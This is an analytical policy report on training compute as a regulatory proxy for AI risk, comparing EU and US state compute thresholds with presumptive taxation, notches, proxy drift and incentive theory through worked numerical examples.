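# Training Compute as a Regulatory Proxy for AI Capability and Risk, Judged by the Record of Presumptive and Capacity-Based Taxes

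## Why regulators and tax collectors use proxies

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union and California, among others, use it to decide which models need special oversight. Their lawmakers worry about dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. This danger is expensive to measure and can't be measured before the model exists. Training compute is known early, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

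Tax collectors have worked around the same difficulty for centuries. A tax office cannot see the income of a trader who deals in cash and keeps poor books, but it can see the trader's floor space, so it taxes by that instead. It can likewise tax a distiller by the size of the still. A proxy is a quantity that an authority uses in place of one it cares about but cannot readily observe. A presumptive tax is a tax on such proxies, from which the office infers income or output without measuring it. Thuronyi (1996), in *Presumptive Taxation*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's handbook on drafting tax law, describes many kinds, from rough guesses about people who never file a return to minimum taxes whose base is written into statute. Yitzhaki, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Presumptive Taxation*, argues that rich countries use them all the time under other names, though most of the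 literature treats them as a makeshift of poorer countries.

AI rules based on compute are only a few years old, so there is little experience to judge them by. There is a great deal of experience with presumptive taxes, some of it bad.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. In this report, FLOP always means a count of operations, which is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers quote in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the count to the distance a car has travelled. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about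 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

For a language model there is a rule of thumb that needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, takes about four operations. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the same convention. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for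 each token, so the full parameter count overestimates their training compute.

Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the EU presumes the model is risky. It is a little over a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. With the training text held at 15 trillion tokens, a developer would cross the EU threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the Californian one at about 1.1 trillion.

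Developers can also calculate the figure from the hardware they used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With Nvidia's H100 chip, and the 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, the model above needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips for some 53 days. Because the two methods use different records, someone who has seen the bill for chip-hours but never the model can still roughly check the figure the developer reports. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. An error of that size would leave this model between the two lines, but could put one at 1.1 × 10²⁵ below the lower line.

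### Why compute and not danger itself

In some industries, regulators can measure risk directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts aviation, which has long accident records and well-understood ways of failing, with advanced AI, which has neither. The closest AI has to a direct measurement is a capability evaluation, in which testers set a model tasks or try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes several problems with relying on evaluations alone. Reliable results come only after the developer has trained the model and spent the money. There is no standard method, so two competent testers can disagree, and a small disagreement could decide whether the law applies. Thorough testing is also expensive. Finally, although a test can prove that a model has a capability, a poor test can miss one that is there.

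Compute does better on most of these counts. Developers have to budget for it in advance, so they know roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and a regulator can ask for precautions during training. The Commission favors compute partly because it combines model size and quantity of data into one number, when each would otherwise need its own threshold.

Training compute is also expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra ran from $70 million to $290 million. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and small firms without an explicit exemption. The expense also discourages one kind of cheating. A developer can always get under the threshold by training less, but, other things equal, this produces a weaker model, which largely serves the regulator's purpose.

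Large training runs also leave traces with other companies, since cloud providers bill by the chip-hour and few firms make the chips. This matters because, according to Thuronyi, presumptions work against evasion only if the indicators are harder to hide than the accounts they replace. Compute meets that condition in principle, but it is less clear that it does in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that companies do not always disclose the exact compute behind a model, or even keep track of it.

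Hardly anyone defends compute as a good measure of danger. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" in the same guidelines that rely on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that any threshold puts the focus on what can be measured, even where some of the risk lies elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and instead defines frontier AI by performance on general benchmarks. Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first-stage filter, an easily applied test that selects models for closer examination, which then determines the safeguards. Much of the disagreement goes away if compute is used only in this way, but it may not stay that way in practice.

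### The vocabulary of presumptive taxes

Israel's tax office used to assess restaurants by location, number of seats and average menu price. This was an ordinary presumptive tax, in which the office estimated profit from things that were easier to observe. A capacity tax is a presumptive tax based on what equipment is assumed able to produce. A fixed yearly charge on each slot machine is close to a capacity tax, because the owner pays the same whether the machine is in a busy bar or an empty hallway.

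Some legal presumptions are rebuttable, meaning that they hold unless the affected party proves otherwise. If an auditor finds deposits in a trader's bank account but no proper declaration, the auditor may treat the deposits as income until the trader shows that they were something else, such as a transfer from another account. The EU's compute threshold works this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

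A notch is a point where a small change in the measured quantity causes a jump in tax or duties. In the 1990s, French farmers with a turnover of up to 500,000 francs could pay tax on a standard profit per hectare. One more sale could push a farmer out of that scheme and change the year's tax bill. Economists look for bunching at notches, meaning an unusually large number of firms just on the favourable side.

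Avoidance and evasion are both ways of escaping a rule, but only avoidance is legal. A company taxed on the assets it holds on the last day of the year can avoid some of the tax by moving assets for that day to a firm the tax does not affect. A shopkeeper taxed on receipts evades the tax by leaving half of them out of the return, which by law must show them all. Economists also distinguish, regardless of legality, between real responses, which change the business itself, and reporting responses, which change only what it declares. If a restaurant is taxed on its seats, removing some is a real response, and declaring forty when there are sixty is a reporting response.

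The table sets three of Thuronyi's taxes beside the European compute rule.

| Case | Hidden quantity | Proxy | Assumed conversion rate | Consequence | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Net profit | Location, seats, menu prices | Multipliers for the trade | Tax bill | A visit |
| Slot machines | Owner's income | Number of machines | Fixed sum per machine | Tax bill | Counting the machines |
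| Farm | Farm income | Area, crop and region | Average profit for the crop in that region, reset every year | Taxable income | Land records, inspection |
| AI model in the EU | Capability, and through it risk | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, presumed to match the most advanced models | Notification, testing, incident reports, security | Developer's own estimate |

The AI rule looks least like the taxes in its conversion rate. A restaurant's tax rises a little with each extra seat, whereas an extra 10²⁴ FLOP adds no duties for a developer unless it takes the model over the threshold, at which point a whole set of duties applies at once. This makes a compute threshold more like the French turnover ceiling than the tax on seats.

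Thuronyi points out that when a presumption replaces the income tax outright, with no right to appeal to the accounts, the tax "is in fact not an income tax at all". It is a tax on whatever the tax office counts, and people respond to it as such. His remark applies to every row, and a compute rule with no second stage would likewise be a rule about compute rather than capability or risk.

### Where the comparison is weak

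A proxy that works very well for a finance ministry could be useless to a safety regulator, because a tax exists to raise money and errors in individual assessments can largely cancel out in the total. Suppose a tax office misjudges the profits of a thousand similar restaurants by 30 percent each, too high or too low at random. Some owners have a real grievance, but the office's total is typically off by only about 1 percent. In safety regulation, catching one dangerous model does not make up for missing another. If developers train ten dangerous models and a filter has a 5 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 percent, and one may be enough to cause the harm the regulator is trying to prevent.

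Even in taxation, overestimates and underestimates cancel out only partly, because they don't fall evenly on both sides. Israeli taxpayers could use either the published standard or proper accounts, and they chose whichever gave the lower tax, so the system as a whole collected too little. A compute threshold that developers can contest is biased in the same way. A developer just above it has good reason to contest its classification, while one just below has no reason to report a worrying model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, but only if it finds out about the model.

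A presumption is also harder to rebut in AI regulation than in tax. A trader can dispute an assessment by producing accounts, and income has an accounting definition, even if people argue over it. A developer has to show that a model is not dangerous, mostly with the same evaluations whose weakness made the compute proxy attractive.

Tax offices use crude indicators partly because they deal with enormous numbers of small businesses; the French system of agreed estimates covered about a million in the 1960s. Thuronyi thinks that rebuilding a taxpayer's true income from wealth and spending takes too much labour for mass use and suits only a few cases. By contrast, few developers build the largest AI models, so a regulator could examine each one closely, which makes it much easier to treat compute as a first step. Similarly, a tax inspector may begin by sending someone who has filed nothing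 a deliberately rough assessment, expecting it to be inaccurate, because it tends to bring in a proper return.

For these reasons, tax evidence can show how people behave once an authority starts counting something, but not how dangerous a model at 10²⁵ FLOP is or how much harm would follow from missing one. It can show how many people bunch below a line, whether they change what they do or only what they declare, and how long a fixed conversion rate stays accurate. The rate becomes less accurate through proxy drift, a change over time in the relation between the proxy and what it stands for. A distiller who is taxed on the size of the still, for example, has a reason to get more spirit out of the same still. Similarly, an AI developer under a compute threshold can get more capability by raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained from a given amount of training compute, or by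 using more inference compute, the operations a model uses when it runs after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference compute. Developers would want both improvements even without regulation, so drift in AI does not depend on anyone trying to escape a rule.

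## How current AI laws use compute

Thuronyi classifies presumptive taxes by whether taxpayers may challenge the estimate and whether officials may depart from it. Classifying AI laws the same way reveals differences that comparing their compute thresholds would not.

### Thuronyi's classification

Under a rebuttable presumption, a taxpayer can appeal the estimate by proving a lower income under the normal accounting rules. If the presumption is irrebuttable, the estimate is final, so Thuronyi wants the presumption defined precisely in the statute or its regulations.

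An irrebuttable presumption can serve as a minimum tax or as the exclusive basis of the tax. Under a minimum tax, a shopkeeper pays tax on presumed or actual income, whichever is higher. Under an exclusive presumption, the tax office never looks at actual income, so a farmer taxed on the value of the land owes the same after a bumper crop as after a failed one. An exclusive presumption is simpler because nobody has to calculate and compare two tax bases, but people with very different incomes can owe the same tax.

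Thuronyi also separates mechanical methods from discretionary ones. A tax on a fixed percentage of a firm's assets requires no judgment from the official, but estimating someone's income from changes in their wealth and their apparent spending requires a lot. Discretionary methods are generally rebuttable, because otherwise officials would have too much power, while mechanical methods may or may not be rebuttable.

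Some taxes are hybrids. Under the French *forfait*, a system of agreed estimates, traders could choose to be taxed on ordinary accounts instead, but those who agreed a figure with the inspector had to keep to it for two years, whatever they actually earned. France also used to presume income from signs of an expensive lifestyle. Taxpayers could not rebut the result, but officials could choose not to apply the method, and had instructions not to where it would be harsh.

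### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and a stricter set for those with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that it will, so it may have to do so before training has finished. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines until a year later.

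In Thuronyi's terms, the presumption is mechanical and rebuttable. With its notification, the developer may submit arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. Rebuttal is harder for a developer that notifies early in a training run than for a trader who contests a tax assessment after the year has ended, because the developer has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

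Thuronyi supports making presumptions rebuttable partly because this encourages taxpayers to keep proper accounts. Similarly, a developer that hopes to move a model out of the more heavily regulated class has a reason to test it, but also a reason to choose tests that make it look less capable.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of users. Under one criterion, a model is separately presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

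Compute therefore decides the classification only if the developer does not rebut the presumption and the Commission does not designate the model on other grounds. The farmer's land tax, by contrast, depends on the proxy alone.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Either body can block the act by objecting within three months, which they can extend by another three. A new figure could therefore take effect without a vote to reopen the whole AI Act.

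In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications that covered the AI Act. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not raise the threshold either. It left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged and kept the Commission's power to amend the threshold by delegated act. It orders new guidance on high-risk AI systems, which fall under a different part of the Act, but this guidance does not affect how developers count compute.

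### The origin of the American figure

American state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which comes from Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023. The order told companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but the rule did not require them to make their models safer.

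The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the Secretary could have changed these thresholds without new legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three states have since put the general threshold into statute, along with the phrase about integer operations, but none adopted the lower threshold for biology or gave an official the power to change the number.

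### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for the developer's later modifications. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

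Frontier developers covered because of compute alone have fairly light duties. When they release a model, they must publish a short report covering details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. This basic report does not have to cover how dangerous the model is. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

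Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in which the model helps to make a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. The developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

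The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face these penalties.

California's presumption applies automatically and cannot be rebutted. A developer could dispute the count of operations or its own revenue, but it has no procedure for arguing that a model above the compute threshold is harmless. Officials also cannot extend the law to a foundation model below the threshold. The legislators acknowledged that this could leave gaps, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

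New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the compute had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

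The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly's text of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies most of California's duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. The statement must name the company, its main owners and its contacts. It does not have to include training compute, though the office may ask for more information.

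Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or a yearly independent audit until 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The engrossed text, which predates final passage, sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law and makes skipping the audit a violation.

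Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork. The three states' laws have nearly identical rules for who is covered, so a developer needs only one compute calculation, but they differ in what a covered developer must then do.

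| Rule | Compute line | What crossing it triggers | Can the developer argue that the model is safe? | Can officials add a model below the line? | Who can change the figure | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Yes, to the Commission | Yes | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | August 2025 |
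| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Basic report and incident reports; risk framework if revenue is above $500 million | No | No | Legislature, after yearly advice | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | No | No | Legislature | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in New York, plus yearly audits of large developers | No | No | Legislature | January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
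| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Reports to the federal government | No | No, unless Commerce redefined the conditions | Secretary of Commerce | October 2023 to January 2025 |

### Reviewing the state threshold

California has the most definite procedure for keeping its figure up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The law gives it five things to weigh:

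- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, ideally before training begins
- how simple it is to work this out
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

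The last three favour compute over capability tests, because developers know compute early and outsiders can partly check it. More surprisingly, none of the five concerns how well a definition picks out dangerous models. The review's stated aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, which is a relative standard. If the leading developers all moved to 10²⁷ operations, the Department could reasonably advise raising the threshold, even if models just above 10²⁶ had meanwhile become more dangerous than they were in 2025. The EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models has the same weakness.

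The California Department of Technology collected public comments on each of the three definitions until 1 June 2026. The department can make recommendations, but only the legislature can change the figure.

The other two states have looser arrangements. New York's office and Illinois's emergency management agency must each publish a yearly report with recommended updates to the law "if any", starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. The New York office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but the act gives it no express power to change the 10²⁶ threshold. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have required a state department to review the definitions specifically, as in California. By contrast, the French farm tax used profit figures that officials reset every year.

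### Compute as a first-stage filter

Heim and Koessler support compute as a first-stage filter if crossing the threshold triggers notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and the results determine the safeguards. They do not think compute is accurate enough to determine safeguards by itself. They also want regulators to update the threshold over time and supplement it with other measures.

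A compute threshold does less harm when it wrongly flags a safe model if crossing it triggers an evaluation rather than a ban. Suppose twenty models cross the threshold and only three are dangerous. Under an evaluation rule, the developers of the other seventeen pay for evaluations that turn out to be unnecessary, whereas a ban on release would deprive the public of seventeen harmless products. But both rules miss a dangerous model below the threshold, however good the evaluation is. Catching it requires a lower threshold or another way to trigger an evaluation.

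In 2024 Heim and Koessler judged that American and European law largely fitted their view. The American law at the time, Executive Order 14110, required little more than information. The European rules also fit well, because the developer first notifies the European Commission and then evaluates the model, and what it must mitigate depends on the risks it finds. Incident reporting and security requirements apply to every model in the class regardless of the results, but it makes sense to protect a model from theft before anyone knows exactly what it can do. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself, and in 2026 it adopted an implementing regulation on these evaluations.

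The state laws only partly follow the argument. Large developers must assess their models, but they set their own capability thresholds, decide whether outsiders take part in the assessment and choose the safeguards. A state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the laws set no minimum level of safety for that framework. Illinois's auditors make a framework harder to ignore, but their job is to check compliance, not to decide whether the model is safe. Frontier developers below the revenue line face no second stage, because the law selects their models but doesn't require anyone to examine them for danger.

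The lack of a right to rebut matters less in these states than it would in the EU, because the duties are lighter. A large developer with a harmless model above 10²⁶ operations can publish an assessment that finds little risk, and then needs few safeguards. Officials also cannot extend the laws to a model below the threshold, which is a more serious problem. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall under the EU's presumption. If it were its developer's largest model, the developer would have no duties under any of the three state laws, even if tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

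## What economic theory says about taxing or regulating a proxy

Economists developed much of the theory of proxies while studying poverty. A government may want to help people who cannot earn much, but it can observe only what they do earn. *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (Akerlof, 1978) compares two ways of helping them. A negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum income and withdraws the payment gradually as earnings rise. Under tagging, the government uses traits such as age, employment status or whether a woman heads the household to identify groups that are needy on average, and gives those groups a different tax schedule.

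Tagging lets a government make large payments at low tax rates. Suppose average income is $40,000 and the government wants to guarantee $10,000. If it pays that sum to everyone, it needs a flat tax of 25 percent on all income. If it can identify the neediest tenth and pay only them, 2.5 percent is enough.

The saving depends on two properties of the tag. It has to correlate with need, because otherwise the money reaches comfortable people and misses poor people who lack the tag. It also has to be hard to change. People can't change their age to collect a pension, but a couple can live apart if the state pays more to single mothers. Akerlof lists as an advantage of some negative income taxes that they give families no reason to split up. These taxes also treat people with similar incomes alike, which tagging doesn't.

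Classification errors can outweigh the advantage of taxing a proxy. *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 1999) describes a model by Nicholas Stern that compares an income tax with fixed charges based on people's traits. The fixed charges are better if officials classify everyone correctly, but the income tax can be better if they make enough mistakes.

A compute threshold tags models by their training compute, much as a tax or benefit rule can tag people by age. Developers can change a model's training compute, unlike a person's age, but they give something up by doing so.

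### The cost of a base that people can change

A tax office that respects basic rights has to announce what it will tax before it taxes it, as Yitzhaki points out, and this gives taxpayers time to change it. Shopkeepers could not respond to a tax on last year's floor space, but people regard retroactive taxes as unethical. The changes taxpayers make cause the tax's excess burden, the loss they suffer beyond the money they pay. Compute thresholds have the same problem, because developers who know the threshold in advance can plan a training run that stops just short of it.

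Most of the cost of running a tax comes from working out the tax base, and a proxy can make this much cheaper. Yitzhaki weighs this saving against the proxy's drawbacks using the marginal cost of public funds, which is roughly what society gives up for each extra dollar of government revenue.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that raising an extra $100 from an income tax costs traders another $20 in lost business and $10 in bookkeeping, and costs the tax office $10 to collect. Traders give up $130 and the government gets $90 of usable revenue, so each usable dollar costs traders $1.44. Raising the same $100 from a tax on floor space might cost traders more in lost business, at $25, but only $1 in paperwork, and cost the tax office only $2 to collect. Traders then give up $126 for $98 of usable revenue, or $1.29 per dollar, which makes the cruder tax cheaper.

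This calculation leaves out how unfairly the floor-space tax falls on different traders. Slemrod and Traxler (2009), in *Optimal observability in a linear income tax*, separate two qualities of a tax base: how accurately officials can observe it and how easily taxpayers can manipulate it. A restaurant's floor space does well on both, and would be ideal except that it is poorly correlated with the owner's income. Profits on shares do well only on the first, because the tax office can easily observe a sale but investors can put off selling.

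In Slemrod and Traxler's model, the government can pay for more accurate measurement of income. When accuracy is more expensive, the government should buy less of it and redistribute less through the tax. The model is about income tax, but its logic suggests that regulators should attach lighter consequences to cruder measures, which favours using compute as a first-stage filter. The model also assumes that nobody can influence the measurement errors. Slemrod and Traxler call this assumption non-trivial, and it is doubtful for developers who estimate their own compute.

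### Taxing what goes into production

Many proxies, including compute, are inputs, and economists have a well-known argument against taxing inputs. An economy has production efficiency if it cannot make more of one good without making less of another. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees (1971) proved that under certain assumptions, a government should preserve production efficiency even when it has to use taxes that distort what consumers buy. It follows that the government should not tax intermediate goods, which firms buy from each other to make other things.

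Suppose a baker can make a loaf with $1 of oven time and $1 of labour, or with 50 cents of oven time and $1.80 of labour. The first method is cheaper, at $2.00 against $2.30. A 100 percent tax on oven time raises the costs to $3.00 and $2.80, so the baker switches to the second method. The loaf now costs $2.80 and the government collects 50 cents. With a tax of 80 cents on the bread itself, the baker would have kept the first method and the loaf would still have cost $2.80, but the government would have collected 80 cents. The tax on oven time raises 30 cents less because the second method costs 30 cents more before tax.

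A charge on compute would lead developers to spend more on better data or algorithms, even where extra compute would have been a cheaper way to improve the model without the charge. But Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem against taxing inputs needs strong assumptions. The government must be able to tax every consumer good at any rate it chooses, and there must be no untaxed profits. Diamond and Mirrlees also generally assume that producers don't harm consumers directly, whereas such harm is the reason for regulating AI.

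The danger in AI comes from what a model can do. A charge on compute would be sensible if compute did the damage itself, as burning coal does. But a developer who responds to a compute rule by reaching the same capability in a more expensive way wastes money without making anyone safer.

### Why weak enforcement changes the answer

The bakery argument assumes that the tax office can see how much bread the baker sells. If it cannot, a tax on ovens may be better than a tax on bread that nobody pays. Kleven, Khan and Kaul (2016), in *Taxing to develop*, call such policies "third-best" and argue that they may suit poorer countries, because the extra revenue can make up for much of the lost production.

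In *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) study a minimum tax that many developing countries impose on firms. Each firm is taxed on either its profit or its turnover, whichever gives the higher bill. A turnover tax is inefficient because it also falls on sales between firms and firms cannot deduct their costs. In an earlier discussion paper, the same economists say it is usually justified on the grounds that turnover is a broader base than profit and a tax on it is harder to evade.

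The trade-off fits into one formula:

tax = τ × (y − μc)

Here τ is the tax rate, y is the firm's turnover, c is the costs it reports, and μ is the share of those costs it may deduct. With μ = 1 this is a profit tax, which does not distort production decisions but rewards firms for inventing costs. Setting μ to 0 makes it a turnover tax, so inventing costs gains the firm nothing. If the tax office could check every invoice, μ should be 1, but the case for a lower μ gets stronger as costs become easier to invent.

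A firm with a turnover of 100 and costs of 80 should pay 5 under a 25 percent profit tax, but if it reports costs of 90, it pays only 2.5. A 5 percent turnover tax brings in 5 whatever costs the firm reports. However, an honest firm with a turnover of 100 and costs of 96 would also owe 5, more than its entire profit of 4, and might close. Whether the turnover tax is worth this harm depends on how much evasion it prevents. Best and colleagues estimate that it reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income in Pakistan.

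The same reasoning gives the best theoretical defence of compute thresholds. A rule based directly on danger would distort development less, but only if regulators could measure danger reliably and developers could not hide it. The defence weakens as capability evaluations improve. It also depends on Thuronyi's condition that the proxy be harder to hide than what it replaces. The case for a turnover tax, for example, fails if firms can hide sales as easily as they can invent costs.

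### When the rule measures only one thing

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. Its main example is a school that pays teachers a bonus based on their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to write and speak well, so a teacher who wants the bonus spends less time on these.

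If the school can measure test results without error, the best bonus for an extra unit of effort on basic skills comes down to:

bonus = B₁ − s × B₂

B₁ is the value to the school of extra effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of extra effort on the unmeasured skills, and s is how much of the second kind of effort the teacher gives up for each extra unit of the first. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and s = 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If s rises to 1 and B₂ to 12, the formula gives minus 2, so the school should not reward test scores. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, s is negative and the bonus should be higher than 10. Measurement error makes the best bonus smaller because it adds risk to the teacher's pay.

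Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about building contractors. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care, and a careless job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no reward for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to check. This holds only if the builder will do some careful work without a bonus.

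A bonus rewards the quantity it measures, whereas compute rules impose duties based on it. Developers then have a reason to shift effort from training compute to algorithmic efficiency and inference compute, which the rules do not measure. How much this matters depends on how well those alternatives replace training compute. If they replace it almost perfectly, the rule changes how developers build dangerous models without reducing the danger much.

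A compute threshold could also discourage safety work. California counts the compute used in later modifications, so a developer just under the threshold has some reason to limit further safety training.

One remedy is to measure more than one thing. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often check quality carefully too. The European Commission's power to designate a model on grounds other than compute could serve the same purpose if the Commission looks at models below the compute threshold.

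### When a compute line is worth having

Balestrino and Galmarini (2005), in *On the Redistributive Properties of Presumptive Taxation*, say that a presumptive base must be strongly correlated with the true base, easy to observe and safe from tampering by the taxpayer. For a safety rule, it also matters how much harm errors do and how quickly the proxy drifts from what it is meant to measure.

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Reviewing a model costs 1 and always reveals any danger, which the developer then removes. Each dangerous model that escapes review does society 20 worth of harm. The regulator should review a group of models if the expected harm from not reviewing it is greater than the cost of review, which here means any group in which more than 5 percent of models are dangerous.

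Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, each review costs 1, and each missed dangerous model costs 20. Reviewing every model costs 100, while reviewing none costs 200. Now suppose the regulator reviews only the models above a compute line, which catches 8 dangerous models and 12 harmless ones. The 20 reviews cost 20 and the two missed models cost 40, for a total of 60. Reviewing the other 80 models would cost another 80 and avoid only 40 in losses, because 2.5 percent of them are dangerous, compared with 40 percent of those above the line.

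If developers redesign 4 of the 8 dangerous models to fall below the line, and these remain just as dangerous, then 6 of the 84 models below it (about 7 percent) are dangerous. Reviewing everything is now cheaper.

| Invented case | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Review everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Compute line, no response | 20 | 2 | 60 |
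| Compute line, 4 redesigned and still dangerous | 16 | 6 | 136 |
| Compute line, 4 redesigned and now harmless | 16 | 2 | 56 |

A compute threshold works well only if compute is strongly correlated with danger. If the two were unrelated, a threshold that flagged 20 models would catch about 2 of the dangerous ones. The total cost would be 180, much higher than the cost of reviewing every model.

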